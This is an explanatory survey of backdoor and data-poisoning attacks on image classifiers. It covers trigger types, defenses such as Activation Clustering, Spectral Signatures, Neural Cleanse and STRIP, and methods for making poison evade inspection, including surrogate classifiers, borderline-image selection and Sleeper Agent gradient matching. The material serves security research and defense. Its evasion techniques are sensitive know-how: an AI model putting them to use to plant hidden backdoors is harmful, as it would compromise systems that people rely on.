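# Advanced backdoor attacks on classifiers: hiding from human inspectors and from defenses

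## From the basic backdoor attack to the advanced attacker

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The backdoor is the rule the model learns in training that assigns any input with the trigger to the attacker's class. Many papers call the backdoor a Trojan. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017. Most of the literature since then concerns classifiers, especially image classifiers.

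A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph represented as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are called its activations. The final layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. If an image gets logits of 2 for cat, 5 for dog and 1 for ship, the network predicts dog, with a margin of 3 over cat. The activations just before the logits are the network's internal description of the image. Researchers treat them as coordinates that give the image's position in feature space.

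Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its predictions on a set of labelled examples are close to the labels. It does not check whether the labels are correct, and backdoor attacks exploit this.

Two numbers measure how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class, the class the attacker wants predicted. ASR must exclude test images that truly belong to the target class, because a model without a backdoor would also assign them to that class. Even with these images excluded, a model without a backdoor can have a nonzero ASR. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), a network trained on clean data assigned 8% of one triggered test set to the target class. An attacker needs both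 numbers to be high, because a user who tests the model on held-out images sees only the clean accuracy and will reject the model if it is low.

### The BadNets recipe

Most later work follows the protocol in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker collects images from a source class, the class they want misclassified, such as stop signs. They add a trigger to each image, such as a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign. They then change the label from "stop" to the target class, "speed limit", and insert the altered images into the training set. The victim trains a classifier on this set as usual. Because the set contains plain stop signs labeled "stop" and stop signs with a yellow square labeled "speed limit", the easiest way for the classifier to fit both is to learn to predict "speed limit" when a stop sign has the square.

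In the experiment with U.S. traffic signs, the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they tried all 90 combinations of source and target digit, using one bright pixel as the trigger. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger.

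These results come from a stronger attacker than the recipe suggests. The attacker in *BadNets* is a dishonest contractor who trains the whole model for the user, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Other experiments show that inserting data alone can be enough. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), 115 poisoned samples blended with a faint random pattern gave an ASR above 97%. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, stress that such an attacker needs to know very little and uses neither the victim classifier nor a surrogate (a stand-in that the attacker trains).

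It is often easy for an attacker to get corrupted data into a training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for scrapers to collect, or who send samples directly to a service that learns from its users. In federated learning, where many devices train a shared model, each participant controls the data and labels on their own device.

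The amount of poison is easy to misread, so it is worth doing the sum once. CIFAR-10, a standard research set of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. A poisoning rate of 5% of the whole set is 0.05 × 50,000 = 2,500 images. If the attacker takes them from nine classes and relabels them all as birds, the bird class swells to 7,500 images and a third of it is poison. Tran and colleagues also report attacks at "5%", but they mean 5% of one class, which is 250 images, or about 0.5% of the whole set. Guo and colleagues use separate symbols for the two rates for this reason. (There is a smaller wrinkle: in *BadNets* the altered images are extra copies and the originals stay where they were, so 2,500 of them would make up about 4.8% of an enlarged set of 52,500.)

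The number of poisoned images an attack needs can vary between network architectures. Tran and colleagues often got an ASR above 90% with 250 poisoned images on one architecture, but on another that frequently failed to install the backdoor, so they used 500.

### Three ways to add a trigger

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a backdoor detector of the same name, gives formulas for the three common kinds of image trigger. In these formulas, $x$ is the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the trigger.

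An additive trigger is a small change $v$ to the pixel values:

$$\tilde{x} = [x + v]_c$$

The brackets mean that each pixel is clipped to its legal range. The attacker keeps the Euclidean norm of $v$ small so that people cannot see the pattern. The pattern may cover the whole image very faintly, as a chessboard does, or change a single pixel by a larger amount.

A patch trigger replaces part of the image:

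$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot u$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else, $u$ holds the patch's pixels, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The yellow square is a trigger of this kind. The attacker makes a patch less noticeable by shrinking the mask.

A blended trigger mixes the pattern into the image and leaves both partly visible:

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - \alpha m) \odot x + \alpha m \odot u$$

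The blending factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the pattern fainter. If a pixel has a grey value of 100 and the trigger has a value of 200 at that point, a patch changes the pixel's value to 200, while blending with $\alpha = 0.1$ changes it to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110. An additive trigger of +3 changes it to 103.

All three kinds work with plain poisoning. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data poisoned with five different patterns. The average ASR ranged from 91.1% for a one-pixel change to 99.9% for the chessboard and a BadNets-style patch, while clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 92%.

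### What the basic attack gives away

High clean accuracy lets a backdoored model pass a validation test, but it doesn't hide the attack from someone who examines the training data, the trained network or the incoming images. What a defender can examine depends on when they step in. Just before or during training, they have the data. After training, they may have only the finished model and perhaps a few clean images of their own. At inference, when the model is in use, they can inspect each input as it arrives.

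Anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will see that the label is wrong. In label review, people compare images with their labels before or during training to catch such errors, but poisoned images are easy to miss in a large dataset. If 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a reviewer who samples at random will find about one poisoned image in every 200, and may take it for an ordinary labelling mistake.

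**Visible patterns.** The same reviewer may notice the same yellow square on many pictures. It is less clear how much visibility matters once the model is in use. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that many systems run with nobody watching the inputs, and that a trigger can pass for part of the scene, as sunglasses or graffiti do. Xiang and colleagues note, however, that an innocent user may put on a pair of glasses and discover the backdoor by accident. Visibility is therefore mostly a problem for the attacker when someone inspects the training set or a human guards a checkpoint.

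Poisoned stop signs and genuine speed-limit signs share a label, but the network recognizes them by different features. The genuine signs have the features of speed-limit signs, while the poisoned ones have those of stop signs and the sticker, so the poisoned signs form a separate cluster in feature space. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses this difference to detect poisoned data. In Activation Clustering, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and splits each class into two groups by their activations in the last hidden layer. The defender then checks whether one group is poison, for example by retraining without it and seeing whether the new network assigns its members to another class.

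With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean. The same clustering on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the network creates the separation as it learns. The method also makes label review practical. In the traffic-sign data, a mosaic of the suspect group showed stop signs with sticky notes on them, all labeled as speed limit signs.

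Spectral Signatures, the defense of Tran and colleagues, relies on the same separation and works at the same stage. For each class, the defender finds the direction in feature space along which the images vary most, removes the images farthest along it, and retrains on the rest. In the hardest case in their main results, with 250 poisoned images labeled "bird", one pass missed 57 of them, but the ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

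There is a theorem behind the method, and it shows what an attacker would have to change. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average positions of the clean and the poisoned images in feature space, let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of each group in every direction, and let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class. A cut along the main direction of variation separates the groups, up to a small error, if

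$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The squared distance between the two averages has to be at least 18$\sigma^2$ when a third of the class is poison, and at least 120$\sigma^2$ when 5% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the defense may still catch an attack that doesn't meet it. But the guarantee gets weaker as the attacker uses less poison, and there is no guarantee if the two averages coincide.

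**One common pattern.** The basic attack stamps the same trigger on everything, and a defender can recover it without seeing a single training image. Neural Cleanse, which works after training, searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images from the other classes into a given class, repeats the search for every class, and flags a class whose patch is abnormally small. Xiang and colleagues do the same for additive triggers and for each pair of source class $s$ and target class $t$. They look for the smallest $v$ that moves at least a share $\pi$ of the source images:

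$$\min_v \; d(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} \mathbf{1}\big(f([x+v]_c) = t\big) \ge \pi$$

Here $D_s$ is the defender's set of clean images from class $s$, $f$ is the classifier, $d$ measures the size of the change, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ counts the images that end up in class $t$. A single fixed change normally has to be large to move all the images in class $s$ to class $t$. If a backdoor links the two classes, a small change is enough, because the attacker's trigger is such a change. Both searches are forms of trigger reverse-engineering.

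A trigger that works on every image also works on an image blended with another, and STRIP uses this to detect triggers at inference. The defender blends each incoming image with several others and checks the predictions. If they hardly change (low entropy), the input probably carries a trigger. To demonstrate this, Gao and colleagues blended a clean handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predictions varied. When they added the trigger to the 8 and repeated the blending, the network predicted 7, the target class, every time.

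In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Fine-pruning, a repair applied after training, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then trains the remaining network a little further.

The evidence for this last defense is mixed. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that it completely nullified targeted backdoors in most cases. When Wang and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets-style patch and several source classes, the ASR fell only from 99.9% to 89.5%. The defense assumes that a separate set of neurons is reserved for the trigger, and they suspect that this is not true of those networks. The two papers used different networks and data, so both results may well be right, but a defender cannot count on a network having separate trigger neurons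 to prune.

### Basic, advanced and adaptive attackers

Each of these defenses relies on some characteristic of the basic attack that an attacker can try to eliminate. To describe what this requires, Wang and colleagues distinguish three types of attacker by their goals and capabilities.

The basic attacker wants a high ASR without reducing clean accuracy. They can insert samples into the training set but cannot see the existing samples or the training process.

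The advanced attacker also wants stealth, meaning that people who inspect the data or the inputs notice nothing, and evasion, meaning that automatic defenses fail. To achieve these goals, they also have enough data to train a surrogate classifier, on which they can design and test their poison before sending it, or full control of the victim's training, or both.

The adaptive attacker fully controls training and also knows which defense the victim uses, and optimizes against it. For example, the pruning-aware attacker in *Fine-Pruning* prepares the network expecting the defender to prune it. This preparation helped only a little in the untargeted traffic-sign attack, where any wrong answer counts as a success. Fine-pruning cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 37% with the preparation, and from 99% to 29% without it.

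The line between the last two attackers is blurred. Wang and colleagues call several published attacks "adaptive" because they were designed against one family of defenses, but then test some of them as "advanced" attacks. For any given attack, it is more useful to ask whether the attacker needs to know which defense is running and whether they can tune the attack against it.

According to Wang and colleagues, a basic attacker cannot achieve most of the added goals, for reasons that differ from goal to goal. Clean-label poisoning, for example, avoids wrong labels by putting the trigger on images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. But a network can classify an ordinary bird photograph from the bird itself, so it is unlikely to learn much about the trigger. The attacker must first disrupt the bird's features with tiny changes to the image. Finding those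 changes requires calculating how a classifier responds to them, and the basic attacker has no classifier to use.

Poison is harder still to hide in feature space. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who only supplies data would have to make poison that resembles the target class inside a network whose architecture and training settings they do not know. They saw no obvious way around their defense under those conditions, but said the question needed more work. Within a year, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described poison that Spectral Signatures mostly could not find. The test helped the defense by telling it which class to search and letting it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned, but it caught none in most of the class pairs. A random draw of 135 images would have caught about fifteen on average, so the poison in those pairs seems to have been closer to the centre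 of the class than many clean images were. This attack uses the surrogate capability, since the attacker optimizes the poison against the features of a network they already have.

The published input-aware attack uses a different trigger for each image. It trains a trigger generator and the classifier together so that one image's trigger does not work on another. This requires control over the classifier's training, so an attacker cannot do it just by posting pictures on the web.

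Even the basic attacker can hide to some extent. A faint chessboard pattern is invisible to a casual inspector and reaches an ASR of 99.9% with only poisoned data, although the poisoned images are still mislabeled. A basic attack can also evade a defense without being designed to, if the defense assumes the wrong kind of trigger. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse identified the attack and its target class in 29 of 30 CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets-style patch and several source classes, but in only 11 of 30 with a one-pixel additive trigger.

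The "all-to-all" attack in *BadNets* is another case. It needs only a different choice of labels, with each digit relabeled as the next one up, so there is no single target class for a defense such as Neural Cleanse to find. Neither trick carries over to other defenses. Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel triggers, among others, and Activation Clustering did almost perfectly on MNIST data with this same shift of labels. A basic attacker can evade one defense by picking the right trigger, but evading several, as well as a person reading the labels, requires some way to optimize the attack.

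### When an attacker controls training

Control of training is the much stronger of the two added capabilities, and Wang and colleagues consider it realistic in only a few situations. One is when the attacker is an employee with access to the training run. Another is outsourced training, where a user who lacks the hardware or expertise unknowingly pays the attacker to train the model. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user sends the contractor a network design and a training set, gets back a set of weights, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out images reaches an agreed level. The contractor can change the data, the labels, the loss function or the weights themselves, and none of these changes show up in the accuracy test.

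Downloaded models belong in the same group, since whoever published the model controlled its training. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for U.S. signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The backdoor survived in a weakened form that lowered accuracy but did not steer the signs to one chosen class.

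An attacker who controls training also limits the defenses available. Guo and colleagues observe that when the attacker trains the model, the user can check only the finished model and the inputs it receives. Label review, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures all need the data the model was actually trained on, which a dishonest contractor will not hand over. An insider is in a somewhat weaker position, because the organization may still have the training set and a colleague could examine it. A defender who scrapes poisoned images from the web can still use all three defenses.

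The table lists the capability that each form of hiding normally calls for, with the exceptions that poisoning alone allows.

| Goal | Signal to be hidden | Capability needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a label review | Labels that contradict the images | A surrogate classifier, to weaken the images' own class features |
| Escape notice by people who look at the images | A visible trigger | Poisoning alone for a fixed faint pattern; a surrogate classifier to optimize the pattern |
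| Defeat Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures | A separate cluster in feature space | A surrogate classifier with features like the victim's, as in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, or control of training |
| Defeat Neural Cleanse and STRIP | One common trigger that works on every image | Usually control of training, for triggers that differ from image to image; poisoning alone where the defense assumes the wrong kind of trigger |
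| Survive fine-pruning | Neurons that respond only to the trigger | Control of training |
| Defeat one particular defense by design | Whatever that defense measures | Control of training and full knowledge of the defense |

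## Collecting data and training a surrogate classifier

In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies altered images that someone else later trains on, and may never see the resulting network. A surrogate classifier, which the attacker trains themselves, lets them test the altered images before handing them over.

Training a surrogate is ordinary machine learning. The attacker needs labelled images of the kind the victim will use, and has to guess the victim's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and training routine. The attacker can then examine every part of the trained surrogate, including the probability it gives each class, the features it computes for an image, and its gradients. Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the network gives a low probability to an image's label. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would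 change if that weight moved slightly. The attacker can also take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to alter an image to get a different result.

Two networks trained on the same images tend to rely on much the same patterns, because those patterns separate the classes. An image that is hard for one network is often hard for the other, and a change that weakens the "bird" features in one often weakens them in the other. Researchers call this transfer, and it is what makes a surrogate useful. How well it works depends on what the attacker takes from the surrogate. A ranking of images from easy to hard transfers fairly well, and much better than tiny pixel changes tuned to one network's gradients.

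### How much data the attacker has

Ideally, the attacker has the victim's own training set. Most of the research assumes this, which is plausible because many people train on public datasets. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) describes its hardest tests as "black-box", meaning that the attacker does not know the victim's architecture or training settings, but the surrogate still learns from the same images that the victim will use.

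An attacker may need only part of the training set to design an effective trigger. In *Poison in the Well*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the CIFAR-10 training data the attacker had for this step. With a tenth of it, the ASR was at least 93.3% for every pairing of three surrogate and three victim architectures.

An attacker who has only independent data from the same domain is in a weaker position. Xiang and colleagues give the example of two databases of dog breeds, one used to train the classifier and the other held by a defender who wants to test it. An attacker with the second database could train a surrogate on it. This is probably the most realistic case for an attack on a company's private data, but none of the experiments described below tests it.

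An attacker who has only images of the target class can use Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs just these and unrelated public images. The term "data-free" is used for two kinds of attack. Feng and colleagues use it for attacks where the attacker has none of the victim's data and trains the surrogate on another public dataset. In DFBA, the attacker uses no data at all and instead edits the weights of a trained network, which requires control of the model.

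### Choosing the faintest trigger that works

The simplest use of a surrogate is as a test bench. Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who repeats the victim's training with different candidate triggers and keeps the smallest one that works. In symbols, the attacker chooses

$$v^* = \arg\min_{v \in V} \|v\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ASR}(v) \ge a \;\text{ and }\; A_0 - A(v) \le b$$

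Here $V$ is the set of candidate patterns and $\|v\|$ is the size of a pattern. $\mathrm{ASR}(v)$ and $A(v)$ are the attack success rate and clean accuracy of a surrogate trained on data poisoned with $v$, and $A_0$ is the clean accuracy without poison. The attacker sets the thresholds $a$ and $b$. For example, if a pattern at sizes 1, 2 and 4 gives an ASR of 35%, 93% and 99% with no loss of accuracy, an attacker who wants at least 90% chooses size 2.

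Each candidate requires a full training run, and the attacker has to know how the victim trains. Xiang and colleagues assume the attacker knows this so that they can test their detector against a stronger attack. The rule also treats size as a measure of visibility, which is only roughly right. But small triggers have another advantage besides being harder to see. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such triggers got past defenses that inspect the training set, even though those defenses do very well against visible patterns.

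The surrogate also shows which source-class images a clean network already misclassifies. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might leave these out of the poisoned images, and that a defender might also leave them out when searching for the trigger.

### Choosing which images to alter

Most attacks pick the images to poison at random. He, Xing and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* that this makes the poisoned images easy to find, because most randomly chosen images lie near the centre of their own class in feature space. They measured how far each image was from that centre in a clean network, and how far its poisoned version was from the centre of the target class in the backdoored network. The images closest to the centre of their own class tended to end up farthest from the target class, where a defense that looks for outliers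 will find them.

Their remedy is to poison images that were already borderline. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean training set and selects an image $x$ with true class $y$ if

$$|s_y(x) - s_t(x)| \le \epsilon$$

where $s_y$ and $s_t$ are the probabilities the surrogate gives to the true class and the target class. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and cats as the target, a dog photograph with probabilities of 0.48 for dog and 0.41 for cat qualifies, while one with 0.97 and 0.01 does not. (Taken literally, the rule also admits a dog that the surrogate confidently takes for a horse, because both probabilities are then close to zero. A surrogate should make few such mistakes on its own training images.)

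He and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model in which feature space is a plane and each class fills a disc of radius $r$ evenly. Put the centre of the target class at the origin and let the poisoned image land at $\tilde{x}$. With many samples, its squared distance from the class, measured in units of the class's own spread, approaches

$$d^2 = \frac{4\|\tilde{x}\|^2}{r^2}$$

The 4 appears because an evenly filled disc has a variance of $r^2/4$ in every direction. A poisoned image at a distance of $1.5r$ scores 9, and one at $3r$ scores 36, so the second is much easier to flag as an outlier. The attacker faces a tradeoff in the same model, because images close to the centre of their own class give a higher ASR when there is no defense. The classifier has to rely on the trigger to fit these images.

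In experiments by He et al., poisoning borderline images instead of random ones made the attack slightly weaker without a defense but stronger against defenses. They added a BadNets-style patch to 100 images, or 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and used ResNet-18 for both the surrogate and the victim. With no defense, the ASR was 99.9% for random images and 93.6% for borderline ones. They then tested four defenses: Spectral Signatures, STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to isolate and unlearn poison during training. The ASR fell to between 0.4% and 16.8% for random images and between 20.2% and 31.3% for borderline ones, so the defenses still stopped most of the attack. An older selection method, which looks for the images that contribute most to installing the backdoor, had an ASR of 99.9% without a defense but only 4.7% to 17.3% with one.

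The gain from borderline images depends on the trigger. With a blended trigger, which was already harder to remove, they raised the ASR under three of the four defenses and made almost no difference under the fourth (81.7%, versus 82.5% for random images).

The ResNet-18 surrogate still helped when the victim was a VGG16, an older and quite different design. The patch attack's ASR under the four defenses was 9 to 15 percentage points higher than with random selection, compared with 14 to 24 points higher on a ResNet-18 victim, so between half and two-thirds of the benefit transferred. This makes sense because the attacker only needs roughly the same images to be borderline for both networks.

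He and colleagues also tested an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training set and poisons a tenth of that part. When the attacker could alter 10% of the set, the ASR under three defenses was 13% to 16%. When the attacker could alter only 1%, and so poisoned 50 images, it was 7% to 9%. Selecting images at random gave an ASR under 3% throughout. An attacker with fewer images to choose from finds fewer borderline ones and also poisons fewer images.

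### Sleeper Agent and gradient matching

Clean-label attacks need more detailed information from a surrogate because the attacker has to work out how to change each pixel. COMBAT finds these changes by training a trigger generator against the surrogate. Sleeper Agent hides the trigger completely during training, and its ablations show how much each part of the surrogate contributes.

The attacker picks a source class (say, dogs), a target class (say, cats), and a small coloured patch as the trigger. They want the victim's network to classify a dog with the patch as a cat. They may alter only some of the cat photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels, and the labels stay correct. The patch never appears in the training data. The victim then trains the network from scratch on the full dataset.

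Souri and colleagues write the attacker's problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\delta \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_s}\big[L(F(x+p;\,\theta(\delta)),\, y_t)\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta),\, y_i)$$

The second line describes the victim, who trains on the altered images and gets the weights $\theta(\delta)$. Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $N$ training images and their labels, $\delta_i$ is the change to image $i$, $F$ is the network, $\theta$ is its weights and $L$ is the loss. The first line describes the attacker's goal, which is for the victim's network to have a low loss on patched dogs labeled "cat". In this line, $D_s$ is the distribution of images from the source class, $p$ is the patch (so $x+p$ is an image with the patch on it) and $y_t$ is the target label. The permitted changes, which form the set $C$, alter at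 most $M$ images, each within the brightness limit.

The attacker can't solve this directly, because $\delta$ affects the result only through an entire training run. Gradient matching replaces the run with a single step. Write $L_{train}$ for the average loss on the $M$ altered cats with their correct labels, and $L_{adv}$ for the average loss on a sample of patched dogs labelled "cat". If the network takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on the altered cats, the attacker's loss becomes approximately

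$$L_{adv}(\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L_{train}) \approx L_{adv}(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{train} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{adv}$$

If the two gradients point the same way, their product is positive and the step lowers the attacker's loss too. The victim then learns the backdoor while apparently just learning about cats. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels of the cat images to minimize

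$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{train} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{adv}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{train}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{adv}\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In a network with two weights, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, which gives $\mathcal{A} = 0.04$.

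The cosine doesn't measure gradient length, which matters because thousands of clean images also influence the weights. Souri and colleagues therefore alter the cat images that produce the largest training gradients on the surrogate.

The surrogate is first trained on clean data, but the victim will train on poisoned data and end up with different weights. To correct for this, the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate on the current version of the poisoned set and continues from the new weights. The table shows how much each part adds when the surrogate and the victim are both ResNet-18 and the attacker alters 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

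| Version of the attack | ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Patch always in one corner | 19.3% |
| Patch in random positions | 34.0% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.4% |
| Random positions and image selection | 63.5% |
| Random positions, retraining and image selection | 85.3% |

The last row uses four rounds of retraining. Two rounds gave 70.7%, and eight gave 86.5%, only slightly more than four rounds did. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for an unpoisoned network. Souri and colleagues also tracked the cosine between the two gradients while the victim trained, and it was much higher for the full attack than for the version without retraining and selection. This supports the explanation, because the victim's gradients have to line up and the attacker can only calculate the surrogate's.

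Under the same limits, with victims trained from scratch, Sleeper Agent averaged an ASR of 80.5% over three architectures, compared with 4.1% for the older attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* and 3.7% for an earlier clean-label attack. The hidden-trigger attack has almost no effect unless the victim starts from the same pretrained network that the attacker used.

The altered 1% consists of 500 cat images, a tenth of that class. The ASR was 72.5% with 250 altered images and 24.7% with 50. When the attacker spread 500 altered images over all the classes, the ASR was 41.9%. Fainter changes also greatly reduced the ASR, to 37.3% when the limit was 8 brightness levels instead of 16.

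On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Souri and colleagues altered 0.05% of the training images and got an ASR of 44% with retraining and 22% without it. Clean accuracy dropped from 69.8% to 67.8%. The 69.8% seems to come from a ready-made network, so a different training routine may explain part of the drop.

Individual trials vary widely around all these averages. Souri and colleagues choose the class pairs at random and report that the full attack on CIFAR-10 exceeds 95% in most trials, so it must fail badly in a few for the average to be 85%. They suggest this happens because some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even when the patch is on it.

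### When the attacker doesn't know the architecture

Souri and colleagues then test the attack when the surrogate and the victim have different architectures. The attacker can match the gradients of several surrogates together, called an ensemble, so that the pixel changes don't depend on the quirks of one network. The next table gives the ASR for three victim architectures, again with 1% of the whole set altered.

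| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network, same architecture as the victim | 85.3% | 72.9% | 75.2% |
| One ResNet-18 | – | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.3% | – | 46.5% |
| Four networks of the other two architectures | 63.1% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Six networks, including the victim's architecture | 68.5% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

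The attack loses more than half of its success when the single surrogate's architecture differs from the victim's. An ensemble recovers much of that loss, even when it excludes the victim's architecture. These results aren't directly comparable, because the attacks in the first two rows retrained the surrogate and the ensemble attacks didn't. Retraining might itself tie the poison more closely to one architecture, but we can't tell from the table whether it does.

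Transfer isn't symmetrical either. Poison made on a VGG11 reached 57.5% on a ResNet-18, while poison made on a ResNet-18 reached only 32.0% on a VGG11. An attacker can't assume the more modern network is the better surrogate.

Ensembles help even when the attacker knows the architecture, because networks with the same architecture learn different weights from different random initializations. Without retraining, using four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one raised the ASR on a ResNet-18 victim from 63.5% to 74.8%. With retraining, four surrogates reached 88.5%, so most of the benefit came from retraining.

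### Two attempts to need less knowledge

Two attacks published in 2025 reportedly transfer almost perfectly. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, NDSS 2025) presents an attack for someone who supplies data and knows nothing about the victim's model. Its trigger slightly changes the strength of a few low-frequency components, the broad, gradual patterns of light and dark that make up most of an image.

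They find it with an evolutionary search, similar to an automated version of the selection rule in Xiang and colleagues' paper. The search starts with a population of random triggers. To score each one, the attacker poisons some data with it, briefly trains a surrogate on that data, records the loss, and restores the surrogate to its earlier state. The attacker also scores the trigger's size and how low its frequencies are, neither of which requires a network. The attacker then mixes and mutates the triggers, favours those that no other trigger beats on all three scores, and repeats. This way, the attacker doesn't have to decide in advance how much ASR to give up for a fainter trigger. Liu and colleagues found that combining these two goals in one weighted sum gave unstable results for some weights.

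The attack success rate (ASR) was above 99.5% on five datasets when the surrogate and victim had different architectures. Across all pairings of four surrogate and four victim architectures on CIFAR-10, the ASR was never below 99.07%, and using the victim's architecture for the surrogate didn't always give the highest ASR.

These figures are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. The attacker mislabels the poisoned images and poisons 5% of the whole training set, and at that rate a BadNets-style patch designed without any surrogate scored between 96.7% and 99.4% on the same five datasets. Liu and colleagues explain the transfer by arguing that success depends on the data, poisoning rate and trigger size rather than the architecture. In their experiments, the surrogate and the victim share both the dataset and the poisoning rate.

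In one ablation, Liu and colleagues chose a trigger on size and frequency alone, which requires no surrogate. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 94.8%, and the trigger was fainter (a Euclidean norm of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the full method). Adding the surrogate raised the ASR to nearly 100%. It also made the trigger more robust to filtering and compression, after which the ASR was 82.5% instead of 64.6%. The surrogate is therefore useful to an attacker, but the attack already worked without it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack does less well against defenses that can inspect or change the victim's model.

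ShadowPrint, the attack in *Poison in the Well*, aims for a very low poisoning rate. The trigger is a blended pattern that covers the whole image, with a blending factor $w$. The attacker optimizes the pattern so that all images carrying it look alike to the surrogate. If $Z_i$ is the feature vector that the surrogate computes for the $i$-th of $N$ triggered images, the quantity of interest is the average cosine similarity between pairs:

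$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i \neq j} \frac{Z_i \cdot Z_j}{\|Z_i\|\,\|Z_j\|}$$

Feng and colleagues write that they minimize this, which must be a sign error, because their stated aim is to raise the similarity. The formula doesn't include the target class, so the optimization only gathers the triggered images in one region of feature space. The victim model then has to learn from the poisoned training data which class that region belongs to. A few poisoned examples should be enough if the images also gather together in the victim's feature space.

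On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues report that ShadowPrint reaches an ASR of at least 96% with only five poisoned images (0.01% of the set), even when those images keep their correct labels. Sleeper Agent needed a hundred times as many to reach 85%, but the attacks aren't directly comparable because ShadowPrint puts its trigger into the training images. ShadowPrint also needs a fairly strong trigger. With $w = 0.2$, which can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, the ASR was above 99%, but with $w = 0.1$ it was between 20% and 57%.

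In the data-free version, the attacker trained a ResNet-34 surrogate on CIFAR-100 and used it to attack victim models trained on other data. The ASR was 91.3% and 85.9% for two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, and 100% for both when trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This is the best evidence here that a surrogate can work without the victim's data. But CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain images of the same size from the same larger collection, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker is closer to having independent data from the same domain than to having none. The attacker must also be able to insert samples into the training set, and Feng and colleagues say this version builds on attacks that use wrong labels.

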